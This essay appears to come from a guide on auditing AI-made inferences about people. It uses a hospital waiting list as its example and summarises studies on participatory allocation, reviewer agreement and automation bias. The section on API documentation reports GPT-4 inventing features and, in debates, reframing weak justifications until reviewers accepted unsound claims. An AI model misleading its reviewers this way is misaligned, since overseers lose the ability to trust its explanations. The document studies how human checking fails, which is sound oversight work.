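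How the researchers asked also influenced the answers. One staff member thought about daily operations and prioritised travel time when she compared pairs, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules. She eventually chose the trained model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. Neither model was simply a mistake, and she could choose between them only because she had seen both. Many participants had trained their final model after writing their rules, so the trained model may also have benefited from reflecting their latest thinking.

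Staff also found inconsistencies in their own decisions. Some had favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, although all were applying the same broad mission. They had also assumed that volunteers would prioritise short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One employee suspected she had been hearing mostly from people who complained. The hospital could correct similar assumptions by showing booking staff how patients' priorities differ from what staff expect.

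### From personal models to an accountable decision

Even if each participant's model is accurate, the models still have to be combined to decide who should receive the food. In the WeBuildAI system, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought the groups should have different amounts of influence. Averaging their suggestions gave the three staff members 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent.

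A staff member makes the final choice from a list of the top twelve options, which shows how each group ranked them. Most participants wanted a person to keep this role because staff might have information that the algorithm lacked. Having a person choose also leaves somebody responsible for each decision.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Its recommendations would have sent about 20 percent of the donations, instead of 5 percent, to the half of the recipient organisations that had received the least. They would also have cut the median distance from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The test couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted these trips or how often staff would have followed the recommendations.

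The people who ate the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally had no experience of how the charity allocated donations, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations represented them instead. These employees could check models of their own priorities, but they couldn't confirm what a family at a food pantry would want. The hospital has the same problem with patients it can't reach by text.

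### A convincing explanation of a false claim

Analysts will have to check many inferences without the person present. Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*, tested this kind of review on the documentation for 1,200 Android and iOS APIs. (An API is an interface that lets an app use other software, for example to find a phone's location.) They asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4, to name up to three ways each API might violate its users' values and to explain why. The model inferred threats to values rather than what particular people value, but the reviewers, like the hospital's analyst, had to judge whether the source supported the claim.

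Seven reviewers, all co-authors of the paper, compared each explanation with the documentation and asked whether it was factual, plausible and specific. A reviewer who wasn't convinced could ask the model to clarify, and then argue with it. By the end, the reviewers had accepted 82 percent of the claims, nearly 44 percent of them only after a clarification or debate. They remained undecided about 14 percent and still disagreed with about 2 percent. The model withdrew about 1 percent.

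Mougouei and colleagues then noticed that reviewers had accepted some reasoning that was hard to trace to the documentation. They gave the model definitions of the values and examples of valid claims, and had it reassess the 364 claims the reviewers had accepted. It confirmed 309. Human raters then examined these, each rating only claims they had not accepted earlier, and found only 229 valid. Both a human reviewer and the model, on its second check, had accepted the other 80.

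Reviewers did catch some errors during the debates, and three of these show how the model went wrong:

- The documentation for a basic login error said nothing about handling personal data. The model invented a "manage user data" feature, and argued that it could expose private information and damage users' public image.
- The documentation for a library that sends web requests didn't mention the environment. The model treated this as a failure to protect the environment.
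- A toolkit for programming shogi, or Japanese chess, didn't require users to know Japanese. The model claimed that it did, and that this showed disrespect for diverse gaming traditions.

The error in the login example is dangerous because most of the reasoning is sensible. If the feature existed, it could expose data, and exposed data could embarrass people. A reviewer who checks whether each sentence follows from the previous one will find little wrong, because the false statement comes at the start. She has to check the documentation to discover that the feature doesn't exist.

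Asking for clarification didn't necessarily make reviewers' judgments more faithful to the source. Mougouei and colleagues found that the model often reframed a weak justification without correcting it. Among the 309 claims the model had confirmed, the final raters validated 78 percent of those that reviewers had accepted immediately, 68 percent of those accepted after a clarification, and 68 percent of those accepted after a debate.

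The researchers take this as a sign that discussion made reviewers easier to persuade. It may have, but reviewers probably questioned the weaker claims more often, so those claims could have had a lower success rate even without discussion. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to choose at random which claims reviewers could discuss. The figures do show that reviewers sometimes agreed with unsound claims after long conversations. *Venturing ChatGPT's lens to explore human values in software artifacts* (Mougouei, Rafi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, also found that the experts and ChatGPT changed their assessments through dialogue.

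In a smaller test in the 2026 study, two raters looked for threats to values in the documentation for 42 APIs, without the model's explanations. They agreed on 21 threats. Measured against these, 68 percent of the model's claims were correct, and the model had found 52 percent of the threats. The 52 percent may be too high because the raters, to save time, worked from a list of values drawn from the model's earlier claims. They could add other values, but they may still have missed some of the same threats as the model.

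### An audit that looks at groups

These error rates come from software documentation, so the hospital would need to measure its own. Suppose it has inferences about 4,000 waiting patients, 400 of whom use an interpreter. It picks 200 patients at random, asks each an open question in their own language, and then compares the answer with the inference. All the figures in this audit are invented:

| Group | Patients sampled | Wrong inferences | Error rate |
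|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who use an interpreter | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Other patients | 180 | 22 | 12% |
| All patients | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The usual formula for a 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / sample size)

The margin of error for the whole sample is 5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between about 10 and 20 percent. For patients who use interpreters, the sample is so small that the range is roughly 20 to 60 percent.

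The hospital shouldn't dismiss the 40 percent error rate just because it is imprecise. If these patients had the same 15 percent error rate as the whole sample, a group of 20 would contain eight or more errors only about 0.6 percent of the time. The result would be less striking if the team had searched dozens of groups for a bad one, since some groups will look bad by chance, which is a reason to choose the groups before the audit.

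The next step is to sample more patients who use interpreters. Suppose the team asks another 80 and finds 32 more errors. The rate is still 40 percent, but the range narrows to about 30 to 50 percent. The team can't now add up all the errors and divide by all the patients, because it has deliberately sampled too many people from one group. That would give 62 out of 280, or 22 percent. It should weight each group by its share of the waiting list:

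0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 12.2% ≈ 15%

The team also has to find the cause. If the tool sends its offers only in English, the model may have treated unanswered messages as a lack of interest. Until the hospital fixes the problem, it should stop using these inferences for patients who need interpreters and ask them directly. Correcting only these patients' records wouldn't be enough, because about 440 of the wrong inferences would concern other patients, compared with 160 for patients who use interpreters.

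*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model's labels can replace people's in a research study. It recommends at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. That may be enough to judge a model's labels overall, but a random sample of 100 patients from this waiting list would include only about ten who use interpreters. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, sampled 198 of a model's outputs by subject area and user attribute so that the check would cover different categories. Three people scored each output independently.

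Having several reviewers helps because any one of them can be wrong. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, a 2026 study of testing for language-model applications, two people independently judged 60 cases. They agreed on 83 percent, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.36. That implies they would have agreed on about 74 percent by chance. An automated judge's judgements matched one person's fairly well (a kappa of 0.44) and the other's hardly at all (0.15).

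### How checking fails

A reviewer can have all the evidence and still not use it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws on two reviews of automation bias. A 2010 review covering aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. A 2012 review focusing on systems that advise doctors reported that relying too much on these systems can lead people to adopt wrong judgements. Both reviews predate today's language models, whose fluent explanations may make the problem worse.

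Lack of time has a similar effect. If the hospital gives an analyst four hours to review 200 inferences, she has 72 seconds for each. She can read the model's explanation in that time, but she probably can't open the log and look for a different one, so she will be judging how reasonable the explanation sounds.

A reviewer also needs the authority to act on what she finds. If a clerk notices that the tool keeps misreading patients who use interpreters, but she can correct only one record at a time, she may end up correcting the same mistake every day. She should be able to suspend that kind of inference until the manager responsible has looked into it. The manager should also have to answer her in writing, since a clerk who never hears back may stop reporting problems.

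The review form often steers reviewers towards approval. If approving a claim takes one click and rejecting it takes a paragraph of explanation, a busy reviewer will approve doubtful claims. In the API study, reviewers could accept a claim immediately, but to disagree they had to ask for a clarification, read it and then give the model a reason. This may partly explain why they accepted so many claims that later raters rejected. The hospital could begin its form with an empty box for the reviewer's own interpretation, and make "wrong" and "no evidence" as quick to select as "right".

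### Which safeguards seem to work

The API study offers some evidence about remedies, although it didn't set out to compare them. Adding definitions and examples to the instructions helped a little, raising the share of the model's claims that were valid from 62 to 70 percent in a test on 33 APIs. Having the model reassess its own claims removed 55 of the 364, but people later rejected 80 of those that remained.

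Using other models as reviewers looks no safer. Mougouei and colleagues asked six newer models to act as experienced app developers and rate the 229 validated claims on five-point scales. Their ratings were fairly close on average, but two models differed by 1.6 points on how well the documentation supported a claim. The researchers conclude that such models can't replace real developers.

Fresh human reviewers helped most, rejecting about a quarter of the claims that had passed every other check. Their reported kappa of 0.86 may overstate their consistency, because the researchers calculated it after the reviewers had discussed their disagreements. The hospital should calculate agreement before any discussion and keep the original judgements.

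Having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer is a sensible precaution, but the API study didn't test it directly. The hospital could test it with a design from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on labelling quotations. The experiment used 200 quotations from each of two collections, and five people labelled each quotation. One group worked without suggestions. Others saw a list of suggested labels, a similar list marked as coming from AI, or a coloured highlight on the suggested label. If the hospital's analysts chose the model's labels much more often when they could see them, the hospital would know that their agreement with the model was partly due to seeing its suggestions.

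The hospital could also mix 20 deliberately false inferences into the analysts' work. Suppose the analysts catch 14 of them, or 70 percent, and find 30 real errors among 200 inferences (also invented figures). If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the true number is about 43, which raises the estimated error rate from 15 to about 21 percent. The team should plant these errors only in the analysts' work, since showing patients false claims about themselves could mislead or upset them.

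Reviewing the inferences about all 4,000 patients would take 400 hours at six minutes per patient. To save time, the hospital could review every inference that might make someone wait longer, and only a sample of those that affect small matters such as the wording of a message. Asking a patient to check an inference about something simple, such as which mornings she can't manage, takes about as long as asking her the question, so the hospital might as well skip the inference.
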